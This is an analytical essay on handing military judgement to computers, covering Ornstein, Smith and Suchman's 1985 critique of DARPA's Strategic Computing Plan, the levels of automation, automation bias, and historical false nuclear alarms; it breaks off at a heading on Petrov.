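# Handing military judgement to computers: Ornstein's warning and the limits of human review

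## What does it mean to hand military judgement to a computer?

Handing military judgement to a computer means using it to work out what is happening in a conflict, or in the run-up to one, and to propose or choose a response. Computer scientists were already arguing about this in the 1980s, when Severo Ornstein and several colleagues warned that letting computers evaluate military situations and make the decisions that follow would create a false sense of security. Evaluating a situation means working out what it is and how much it matters, before anyone chooses a response. The usual reply to the warning is that a person will check whatever the machine proposes, but the strength of that reply depends on how much of the decision is still open when it reaches the person.

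Armed forces are moving quickly in this direction. In April 2026 the US defence department approved a targeting doctrine that allows more use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents that Bloomberg saw and Amoussou (2026) summarised in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

### Four stages of a decision

A decision to use force usually takes the form of an order, and a good deal of work comes before it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided that work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage separately and to a different degree. They also cautioned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so partly automating a person's work changes the job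 as well as reducing it.

Suppose an unknown aircraft is approaching a warship. The first stage is gathering information. The ship's radar detects the aircraft, and the crew collect its height, speed and course, listen for its transponder's identifying signal, and perhaps call it on the radio. The second stage is analysis, which uses this information to identify the aircraft as, for example, an airliner slightly off its route, a patrol plane observing the ship, or an attacker. Someone then has to choose between waiting, sending another warning, turning the ship and firing a missile. The last stage is carrying out that choice, which machines mostly do if the choice is to fire a missile.

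An aircraft approaching at 600 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres a minute, so if the radar finds it 80 kilometres out, the crew have eight minutes at most for everything they must do.

Evaluation, in the sense of Ornstein's warning, happens almost entirely during the analysis. Public debate about military AI tends to focus on the later steps of giving the order and pulling the trigger.

### Ten degrees of automation

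The best-known scale for how far a machine has taken over comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people could operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, with a computer doing part of the job. In the version that Parasuraman and his co-authors used in 2000, slightly simplified, the scale's ten steps are as follows.

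1. The computer gives no help, and the person takes every decision and every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
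8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program settles whether the person hears of it.
10. The computer selects and acts, and ignores the person.

In the policy debate, a person is *in the loop* when nothing happens until that person approves, which is the case up to step 5. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts unless the person stops it, which is step 6. The machine may do the same work at both steps, and the screen may look identical. But if the officer does nothing, because she is busy, unsure or looking at another aircraft, the missile stays in its launcher at step 5 and launches at step 6.

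For military purposes, though, the scale has a gap. Nearly every step is about options and actions, and hardly anything in it concerns who assessed the situation. That made sense for the original problem. One program from Sheridan's laboratory at the time had a mechanical arm take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box, which required no judgement about whether anything was hostile. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the ten levels more seriously than anyone expected. The 2000 paper dealt with the gap by grading each of the four stages separately. Here is the ship again, graded that way.

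| Stage | Low automation | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Operators watch the raw radar and choose where to look | Software merges the sensors, and operators can still call up the raw signal | Software filters the contacts, and operators see only what passes the filter |
| Analysing | The officer works out what the aircraft is from its height, speed and signals | Software proposes an identity, and the officer confirms or changes it | Software assigns the identity, and the officer reads it |
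| Choosing | The officer thinks of the possible responses and picks one | Software ranks a few responses, and the officer picks one | Software picks, and the officer has seconds to veto, or no veto at all |
| Carrying out | The crew aim and launch | The crew launch, and the missile guides itself | The system launches and reports afterwards |

With low automation throughout, the officer decides everything, including what to investigate. In the middle column, she decides whether to believe the proposed identity and which response to order. At the high end, she decides only whether to switch the system on and whether to stop it, and she may have to make the first decision hours before any aircraft appears.

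Real systems mix the columns. A navy might give analysis a high level of automation and choosing a middle level, and it could still truthfully say that no missile leaves the ship without a human order.

### How a recommendation can settle the matter

Suppose a navy does exactly that. The officer's screen now shows a red symbol marked "hostile, 85 per cent" above a list of three responses, with firing at the top. She can pick any of them, but she is choosing how to respond to a label that the software assigned before she looked. Waiting another minute may not be on the list. If she doubts the label, she has to redo the analysis from the aircraft's height and transponder signal in whatever remains of the eight minutes.

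*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a larger case on land. Intelligence analysts ask a system for targets in their area. The system combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from nearby civilians. It returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst selects a target and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for a plan that uses only the aircraft and other weapons already on station. The new plan has a larger blast radius and comes with a new estimate of civilian harm. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh that risk against the chance that the target escapes.

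People make every formal choice in that story, but everything they weigh comes from the same software: the order of the list, the confidence level and the estimate of civilian harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A site that the software ranks four-hundredth may never reach a human reviewer. "Concealed vehicle formation" and "lorries parked under trees" can describe the same photograph but invite different decisions. If the program does not generate an innocent explanation, the analyst has to think of it unaided. None of this requires a malfunction, and speed makes it harder to undo. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that is meant to produce the choices themselves faster than any staff could.

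Human staffs also routinely shape commanders' choices by evaluating information for them. Nobody in charge of a fleet reads raw radar, and a lieutenant who calls out "hostile" frames the captain's choice as firmly as a red symbol would. The worry about computers therefore seems to depend on more than the fact that someone or something else did the evaluating. It has to be about particulars: whether the captain can question the evaluator and get a useful answer, how fast the evaluations arrive, how well anyone knows when they tend to be wrong, and whether every ship with the same software will make the same mistake on the same day.

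Keeping the person out can also be safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of the F/A-18, a US Navy fighter. Its pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual's instructions are to stay out of the loop and watch closely. Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security, which Ornstein's group had blamed on the machines. Her example strongly supports using a computer to carry out an action when everybody agrees on what should happen and the computer is steadier. It is much weaker support for automating evaluation, because the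 pilots already know what they are dealing with.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The software in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's story is a *decision-support system*, which analyses information and recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. The US military's Maven Smart System is a current example. Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), gives the standard American definitions. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If it is designed to let an operator step in and break off an engagement, it is "operator-supervised", or on-the-loop. A *semi-autonomous* weapon, such as a homing missile that a pilot fires at one particular aircraft, engages only the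 targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The difference between an autonomous weapon and decision support is whether a person approves each strike, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. A ship's gun that automatically fires at anything small and fast coming straight at it is an autonomous weapon, even if its program is crude. Software that reads a million intercepted messages and ranks several hundred people for attack is decision support, as long as a person approves each strike.

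The American directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that it does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions to this review include operator-supervised systems that protect crewed vessels from sudden or massed attack, so long as they target equipment and not people.

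Decision support mostly falls outside these rules. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. This is a little odd, because the department lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritising selected targets among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. On the memo's reading, the directive covers that work inside a weapon but not very similar work on an analyst's workstation. The definitions date from 2023 and are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that they need an update, though not an overhaul, and that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

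### Trusting a machine too much, or too little

How well a person checks a machine depends a good deal on how they treat its advice. *Over-reliance* means depending on a machine's judgement more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Identification software may be excellent over open ocean and poor near a crowded air route. An officer who relies on it equally in both places is over-relying on it near the air route, whatever its average accuracy.

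*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. For example, the officer sees the label "hostile" and never checks the aircraft's height. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) follows earlier research in dividing these mistakes into two kinds. An *error of commission* is following wrong machine advice, as when the officer fires on an airliner because the screen marks it as hostile. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an attacker flies in along an airline route, the software classifies it as civilian traffic, and nobody checks.

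The bias is a habit of relying on the software without checking it, and it only sometimes causes an error. An officer who fires solely because the software classed an aircraft as hostile shows the same bias whether the aircraft is a bomber or an airliner, but only shooting down the airliner leads to an inquiry. A good operational record is therefore weak evidence that officers were checking the software's output.

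A related fault is *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less often than its chance of failure warrants. For example, a watch officer might compare the display with the raw radar every ten minutes in her first week but only once a shift by her third month, although the equipment is no more reliable.

People also make the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting machine advice that is as good as the available alternative, or better. Kahn and her co-authors give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own wrong judgement. They add that a person without automation bias isn't necessarily averse to machines, and may just be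 using the advice as intended.

*Calibrated trust* is, roughly, trust that rises and falls with how reliable the machine is in the case at hand. An officer with calibrated trust accepts the software's identification far out at sea but asks for the raw track near an air route.

Calibration also requires the *base rate*, which the machine may not have. The base rate is how common something is before any particular warning or piece of evidence arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 1,000 unknown aircraft approaching a ship in peacetime is an attacker, and that the software flags 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless aircraft. Out of 100,000 aircraft, 100 are attackers, and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 99 of its 1,098 warnings, or about 9 per cent, are real. The manufacturer could honestly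 call this system 99 per cent accurate, but an officer who took that figure as the chance that a flagged aircraft was hostile would be wrong by a factor of eleven. In a war in which one unknown aircraft in ten is an attacker, about 92 per cent of the same software's warnings would be real. Nothing on the radar distinguishes the two cases, so the officer has to know whether there is a war on.

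## What did Ornstein and his colleagues warn of in the 1980s?

Severo Ornstein had worked on military computers. He trained as a geologist, learned programming from a colleague at an oil company, and in the 1950s joined MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to work on SAGE, a computerised air-defence network for the US Air Force. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015), he recalls that his superiors told him to specify what information one sector of the country should pass to the next when it handed over a tracked aircraft. He found this absurd because he knew nothing about air defence. The Air Force officers who monitored the project did not understand the programming, and the programmers were still asking them how the manual system worked. He "just sat down and wrote what I thought should happen", and another programmer turned it into code.

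Ornstein admits that his view was probably naive and that the people running the laboratory understood much more. Still, a military program's responses depend on somebody imagining the situation in advance, and that person may never have seen one like it.

When his division left to form the MITRE Corporation, Ornstein stayed because he didn't want to become a civilian employee of the Air Force. The museum's catalogue entry, *Ornstein, Severo oral history*, lists him as a lead hardware engineer on the team that built the switching computers of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He then moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Roland and Shiman (2002) trace the protest to an electronic discussion group that formed there in October 1981 to talk about nuclear war and the role of computers in it. Their book, *Strategic Computing*, is a history that the US defence research agency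 DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. The group took the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, and Ornstein became chairman. It incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his proposed shield against Soviet missiles.

### The Strategic Computing Plan

DARPA gave the new group a second subject that October when it published *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan for a programme to create "machine intelligence" at an estimated cost of $600 million over the first five years. The programme would fund microchips, parallel computers and AI software, above all *expert systems*, programs that apply a large set of rules drawn from the practice of human experts. Three military projects would demonstrate the technology.

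The first was an autonomous land vehicle. DARPA imagined a scout that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, plan its own route, identify targets and report back. That would take about 6,500 rules running at 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems averaged about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second.

For the Air Force, DARPA proposed a "pilot's associate", which would monitor the aircraft's systems, take over routine chores and offer tactical knowledge from more experienced pilots. For the Navy, it proposed a battle-management system for an aircraft-carrier group, which would display the battle area, form hypotheses about what the enemy intended, rank them by likelihood, generate possible courses of action and simulate the outcome of each. The commander would pick one, and the system would write up the plan and send it out. Of the four stages of a decision,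 the Navy's software would do much of the analysis, including evaluating the enemy's intentions, and draw up the options, while a person would make the final choice.

DARPA based its case on the unpredictability of war. The armed forces had adopted many computers to keep up with faster weapons, but those computers followed inflexible logic and failed when the enemy did something new. DARPA cited a recent conflict in which one side relied on a radar that could supposedly track aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but nobody in the field could program it. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write new software and fly it out to the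 radars, which took several days.

The most demanding case in the Plan was defence against nuclear missiles. DARPA expected that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems" for this, because they would have to react so quickly. It added that the factors affecting such decisions would be highly complex and unpredictable.

### The argument of the 1985 article

Ornstein wrote his answer with two other members of the group, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman. Their article, *The "Strategic Computing Plan"*, came out in February 1985 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American society of computer scientists. Computers and People (1985) reprinted it that spring. They were worried about automated decision-making in critical military situations. They did not object to military projects as such, and they called AI an important new technology.

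1. Weapons have become more powerful, so a mistake can do more damage than ever before.
2. More time and distance separate planning from execution, so commanders depend on large, complicated systems of control and communication.
3. Battles move faster, so a miscalculation can get out of control before anybody corrects it.
4. The gravest threat in war comes from events that nobody predicted.
5. Every computer system responds appropriately only to a limited range of situations, and machines lack the common sense with which people handle the rest.
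6. People with judgement have been the main insurance against accidents, and so far they have always had enough time to step in.
7. In some situations there may be no way to decide reliably, "with computers or with humans".

Ornstein and his colleagues concluded that relying more on automated decisions in such situations increases the danger, and that the promise of reliable machines gives policymakers and the public a false sense of security. The underlying problem, that two countries could destroy each other in less than an hour, was political, and they expected a technological solution to fail as earlier ones had.

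Ornstein, Smith and Suchman also accuse DARPA of circular reasoning. Faster battles push commanders to rely on computers. The computers can't handle the uncertainty, so commanders have to rely on people. But people can't cope with the complexity without help from computers, so the armed forces need new and more powerful ones.

They base this on a quotation that leaves out part of what DARPA wrote. DARPA said leaders would continue to give routine work to computers, but would "often be forced to rely solely on their people" when something unpredictable happened. The article replaces the routine work and the word "often" with an ellipsis, which turns a frequent difficulty into a general one. DARPA also argued that a more flexible computer would break the circle.

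That answer works only if the new computers don't themselves make war faster or stranger. DARPA's own radar story suggests they might. The enemy had the same radar, which presumably helped it find a manoeuvre the radar could not follow. If both sides have the next generation of machines, both can search for situations the machines can't handle.

Ornstein and his colleagues thought that common sense could not be written down as rules. In their example, someone who gives a friend directions to her house doesn't mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres. The friend will deal with those from general experience, and neither of them could say beforehand which part of that experience will be needed. The three authors wrote that expert systems did not have "the common sense of even a small child", so an unexpected event could set off a bizarre reaction. They cited false alarms in the American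 missile-warning system, some of which had started the early stages of a full alert before people intervened.

Ornstein and his colleagues blamed the Plan for the false sense of security, years before anyone could have built the machines, but they also blamed their own profession. In the 1950s many people had expected fully automatic translation to arrive soon, and it still hadn't. When researchers failed to give a machine "reasoning" or "understanding", they tended to redefine the word to fit what the machine could do. A general or a senator who took the word in its ordinary sense would then expect far too much.

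The most radical step concerns humans. If nobody can decide reliably in the time available, a person checking the machine's proposal can't either. The article therefore only conditionally supports the usual reply to Ornstein's warning, that a human will check. Human review has worked because there has been time for it. The argument also leaves a gap in the case against automation. Showing that a machine would be unreliable in a five-minute crisis does not show that it would be worse than a president woken at three in the morning, and the authors never make that comparison. Their solution was to change the political situation that produces five-minute crises, which is consistent but of little help to an officer already in one.

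### Which premises depend on the technology of the 1980s

The power of weapons and the distance between planner and battlefield depend little on how capable computers are. The pace of war doesn't either, except that better computers may quicken it. A missile's flight time, for example, is the same whether the warning computer runs on 100 rules or 100,000. The claim that people have had time to intervene is historical. It was true in 1985, according to the authors, but would stop being true if flight times or procedures left no time, even if computers never improved.

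Technical progress could weaken the claim about common sense more than the others. Part of that claim describes the expert systems of the day, and the description could go out of date. The rest is an argument that nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. This is a strong objection to a program whose knowledge consists of rules that people have written out, but a weaker one to a machine that acquires its background knowledge some other way. Determining whether present-day AI has done so requires evidence that nobody had in 1985.

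Both parts of the warning rest on the claim that any computer system, with or without AI, is limited in the situations it can handle. That is true in any decade, but it is also true of people, so it doesn't settle whether a person or a computer should decide. That depends on how often each one's limits cause trouble in the situations that actually occur, and whether each can detect when it has reached them.

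Whether anyone can decide reliably depends on the time and information available. A better computer might extract more from the same radar signals, but the signals may not show some of what a leader wants to know, such as whether the other side launched on purpose. The three authors rightly wrote that reliable decisions "may" be impossible, because they give good reasons to doubt a plan that assumes such decisions but don't prove that no one can make them.

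### R2-D2 for President

The article cites a Senate exchange in April 1984 as evidence that officials had too much faith in computers. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, appeared before the Foreign Relations Committee with Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, and the head of the Strategic Defense Initiative, General James Abrahamson. One proposal was to use lasers in space to hit Soviet missiles in their boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before they released their warheads. The panel acknowledged that this might leave the White House no time to decide, and might even require a computer to make the decision.

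According to the Los Angeles Times report that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quote, Senator Paul Tsongas exploded. He said that perhaps the country should run R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for President, since "at least he'd be on line all the time". He asked whether anyone had told the President that he was out of the decision-making process, and Keyworth replied that he certainly hadn't. Senator Joseph Biden asked whether an error might provoke the Soviet Union into a real attack. When Biden began to suppose that the President himself made a mistake, Cooper interrupted, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that Cooper had just convinced him that he didn't want Cooper running the programme.

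The three authors thought Cooper's remark showed a belief that computers could take over critical decisions and make up for deficiencies in human judgement. They may have read too much into it. Roland and Shiman write that Cooper was losing his temper with questions he considered hypothetical, and that he accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". Cooper also later recalled that he had not expected the missile shield's technologies to succeed in his lifetime, and that he had moved as many of them as he could out of DARPA and into the new missile-defence office.

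The panel's statements about timing are much better evidence, because they came from the officials responsible, did not depend on anyone's mood, and followed from how missiles fly. A president could at best have been on the loop, with a few minutes or less to stop the lasers, and might not have had even that chance.

The exchange confuses Strategic Computing with missile defence, as the public often did. Strategic Computing was DARPA's AI programme, and missile defence was not among its three projects, although DARPA noted that the technology for the Navy's battle-management system could also serve missile defence. Firing a defensive laser at a false alarm would probably destroy nothing that matters, whereas launching a retaliatory nuclear strike on a false alarm would start the war. Biden asked how the Soviet Union would interpret the laser, which is a serious worry but a smaller one than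 computers launching missiles at cities.

### The case for the Plan

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman say the Plan promoted the view that machines could largely, if not totally, replace the human element in critical decisions. This is unfair as a criticism of the systems for pilots and naval commanders. DARPA described the pilot's associate as "not replacing but complementing the pilot", and its battle-management system left the choice of action to the commander. The criticism fits the autonomous vehicles better, because DARPA looked forward to machines that could carry out attack missions with complete autonomy. It also expected missile defence to be almost completely automatic.

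DARPA had a real problem to solve. It described combat pilots as "regularly overwhelmed" by the data they had to use for life-or-death decisions. Keeping computers out of the cockpit would leave those decisions with a person who was already missing things. DARPA argued that if software took over the lower-level work, people would have more attention for setting objectives and making judgements. That argument is a serious one for anyone who wants more human judgement in war, because tired and overloaded people don't exercise much of it.

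The Plan also addressed the fear of inscrutable machines. DARPA said expert systems were not black boxes, because they could explain the reasoning behind a decision and users could quickly change their rules when the enemy changed tactics. The commander of the carrier group would see the software's rating of how likely an attack was, along with the reasons for it. This is a sensible design, and it would help users catch mistakes that show up in the explanation, such as a rule that plainly doesn't apply. It would help less when the rules leave out a relevant consideration, because the explanation would leave it out too.

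Finally, DARPA hoped that stronger defences against massed conventional forces would make a major war less likely. The article does not address this claim, which is at least plausible, because a country that can stop an invasion with conventional weapons has less reason to use nuclear ones.

The Pentagon's outside advisers also looked at the programme. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), by a task force under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, appeared two months before the article. The task force thought DARPA was "absolutely right" to drive the research with three specific military problems. It also listed ballistic missile defence among the seven applications with the highest military payoff.

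The members could not agree, however, on how soon any of this would work, or on how useful autonomous vehicles would be in combat. One comparison in their summary supported the critics' case. A laboratory demonstration typically used 100 rules and could take a day to respond, while a life-or-death application would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. The task force warned that obtaining the rules might cost more than everything else combined, because someone would first have to understand the human behaviour the machine was meant to copy.

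Roland and Shiman report that two members dissented more openly. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software development for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the Plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". Robert Everett, the president of MITRE and a leading figure on SAGE when Ornstein worked there, said that the military needed a "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to solve" more than it needed computer power. Neither man shared the politics of Ornstein's group or wanted to stop the programme, but their doubts about AI were close to his. That makes it harder to dismiss the technical half of the article as a cover for pacifism.

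### *Computers in Battle* and the problem of testing

Ornstein returned to the subject in 1987 with "Computers in Battle: A Human Overview", the opening chapter of *Computers in Battle*, a collection edited by David Bellin and Gary Chapman (Jacky, 1989). According to the Los Angeles Times review, *The Trigger Finger and the Computer*, all the contributors opposed the growing computerisation of the armed forces, and a central theme was that nobody could properly test the software for missile defence.

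Engineers find the faults in a large program by using it under real conditions. According to estimates in the review, missile-defence software would need between 10 million and 100 million lines of code, compared with about 100,000 for the space shuttle. It would have to work the first time, because the only realistic test is a nuclear war. Simulations help, but as the computer scientist Alan Borning wrote in his chapter, designers test for "exactly those circumstances that they anticipate may occur".

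David Parnas, another contributor, was the best-known advocate of this objection. He was a software engineer who had resigned in 1985 from a government panel on computing for missile defence because he believed that no one could ever justifiably trust the software. His argument overlaps with Ornstein's, but Parnas doubted that the program would do what its designers intended, while Ornstein, Smith and Suchman worried that it might do exactly that in a situation the designers had never imagined. Better methods of checking code would address some of Parnas's concern but very little of theirs. In the radar story, for instance, the program could have been free of programming errors and still lost all four aircraft.

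The historian Paul Edwards, who wrote the book's chapter on the history of computers and weapons, was more interested in why the idea appealed so much. In later work he described how systems such as SAGE encouraged Americans to picture the Cold War as something commanders could watch and control from a room full of screens. His account helps explain why a false sense of security might take hold, but it does not address whether any particular system deserves confidence, which is what Parnas and Ornstein were arguing about.

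### What became of the programme

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research under Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, though it had some remarkable technical successes. Its managers dropped the weak parts and regrouped the strong ones under a new name, "high performance computing". A set of "grand challenges" for fast computers replaced the aim of machine intelligence. Jacky points out in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the missile shield was never built.

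The programme's history also supports the complaint about inflated promises. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, mainly wanted to advance the underlying technology, but Cooper insisted on presenting the programme as concrete military products because generals and members of Congress would pay for those. He and his colleagues also told Congress that Japan was about to overtake the United States in AI, although they had visited Japan and thought it was far behind. At a conference in 1985, one participant said "We've got the money" and declared the programme already a success.

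So the critics were right about the expert systems of the 1980s, as were Brooks and Everett. The failure of those systems is much weaker evidence about the rest of the argument. Testing whether automation makes a fast crisis safer or more dangerous would have required a machine that could evaluate a battle as well as an experienced officer, and DARPA never produced one.

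## When has a human check on a military warning worked, and when has it failed?

People caught false warnings of nuclear attack in 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983. Each time, something besides the alarm gave them a reason to doubt it, and they had time to wait a few minutes. Human checks on air-defence weapons have a worse record. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner that the ship's computer had identified correctly, and in 2003 the crews of Patriot missile batteries accepted wrong classifications and killed three airmen on their own side.

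| Case | What the machine showed | What else people had to go on | Time | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | A missile attack, at the highest alarm level | No predicted points of impact | 15 minutes or more to impact, had it been real | Treated it as false |
| Test data, 1979 | A mass missile attack | Satellites and radars that showed nothing | Under six minutes to a ruling | Launched fighters and a command aircraft, then stood down |
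| Failed chip, 1980 | Missiles in changing numbers | Silent sensors, and screens that disagreed | Minutes to disbelieve it, about half an hour to end the alert | Started bomber engines, then stood down |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missiles | His own idea of how the United States would attack | Up to 15 minutes before radar could help | Judged it false |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A civilian airliner | The crew's belief that it was hostile | A few minutes | Shot it down |
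| Patriot, 2003 | Incoming missiles | Very little | Almost none, if the label was right | Fired |

### The moon over Greenland

The first station of the American missile-warning radar network, at Thule in Greenland, entered service at the start of October 1960. Its antennas swept two fan-shaped beams over the Arctic, one above the other. A missile would climb through them, and a computer would use the echoes to predict where the missile would land. The results went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

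On 5 October the moon rose into the lower beam and set off alarm level five, the highest at the time. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an internal Air Force study, the computer predicted no impacts, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. The moon reached the upper beam 20 minutes later. A missile might be only 15 minutes from its target when the radar first detected it, so a real attack could have been over by then.

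In 1957 the Air Force asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) points out that nobody had thought about the moon. After engineers filtered it out, vehicles driving near the antennas set off alarms, and later satellites and their fragments did too. The designers had not anticipated any of these situations, and Ornstein, Smith and Suchman predicted this kind of failure for any computer system.

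The officers probably reacted calmly, though *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) notes that some accounts describe a "sense of panic". A second official history, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, agrees with Ray that officers treated the alarm as false. Both histories were secret when written, so neither was meant to reassure a worried public. Other accounts are more dramatic. Borning writes that the system reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and Time describes a television re-creation in which officers thought of advising Washington to retaliate.

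### A test attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. The data came from a simulated attack and had entered the live warning system during a test.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the episode to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received the false display from NORAD but also had direct lines from some of the sensors. Within 60 seconds, their officers noticed that the sensor data didn't match the display. The satellites that sense heat from rocket motors were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no missiles. Senior officers conferred and ruled the attack false in under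 six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

Ten fighters had taken off by then. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. He was pleased with "a system design that places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes".

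He also told Carter that the failure could not happen again, because connecting the test computer without advance notice was now banned. This was premature, because nobody had established what went wrong. Hartinger (1980), the general in command of NORAD, reported after four months of investigation that tests could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the familiar story that a technician loaded the wrong tape, but that account is more definite than the investigation's findings allow. People bear some of the blame in any case. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, and its superiors had refused for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified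 documents.

The same collection quotes a story from Robert Gates, later defence secretary, about Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. An aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the country had to hit back, and he was a minute from phoning the President when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but the hour fits the June 1980 alarm at least as well, and Gates was telling the story second-hand. Brzezinski had no sensors of his own, so he had to rely on people who did to check the warning.

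### The 46-cent chip

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages over them all day. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip began to fail and randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation, describes a false alert on 3 June 1980. At about 2.26 a.m., a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. The screen then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, and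 later the Pentagon's screen showed missiles from submarines.

Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. NORAD's staff could not see the faulty messages because they had no display of what their own computers were sending out.

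Ending the alert took much longer than deciding it was false. According to NORAD's chronology, in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, the whole episode lasted about half an hour, and the Pentagon called the first formal conference 14 minutes after the first missiles appeared on a screen. The duty officer then called a higher-level conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That step automatically triggered other preparations, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

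Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missile warnings came back, and Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines. The duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, which left the officer nothing to evaluate. Hart and Goldwater defended the engine starts as prudent, since bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape and starting an engine commits nobody to a war. Their argument is reasonable for a single alarm. After the second, the Air Force changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed before alerting the bombers.

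These officers had a lot of practice. In the 18 months to June 1980 the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about things their sensors had picked up, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four went to the next level, and none reached the level that brings in the President. Such experience makes people good at spotting false alarms, but it could also lead them to assume that a warning is false. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers would have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had already complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

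### Petrov and the five missiles

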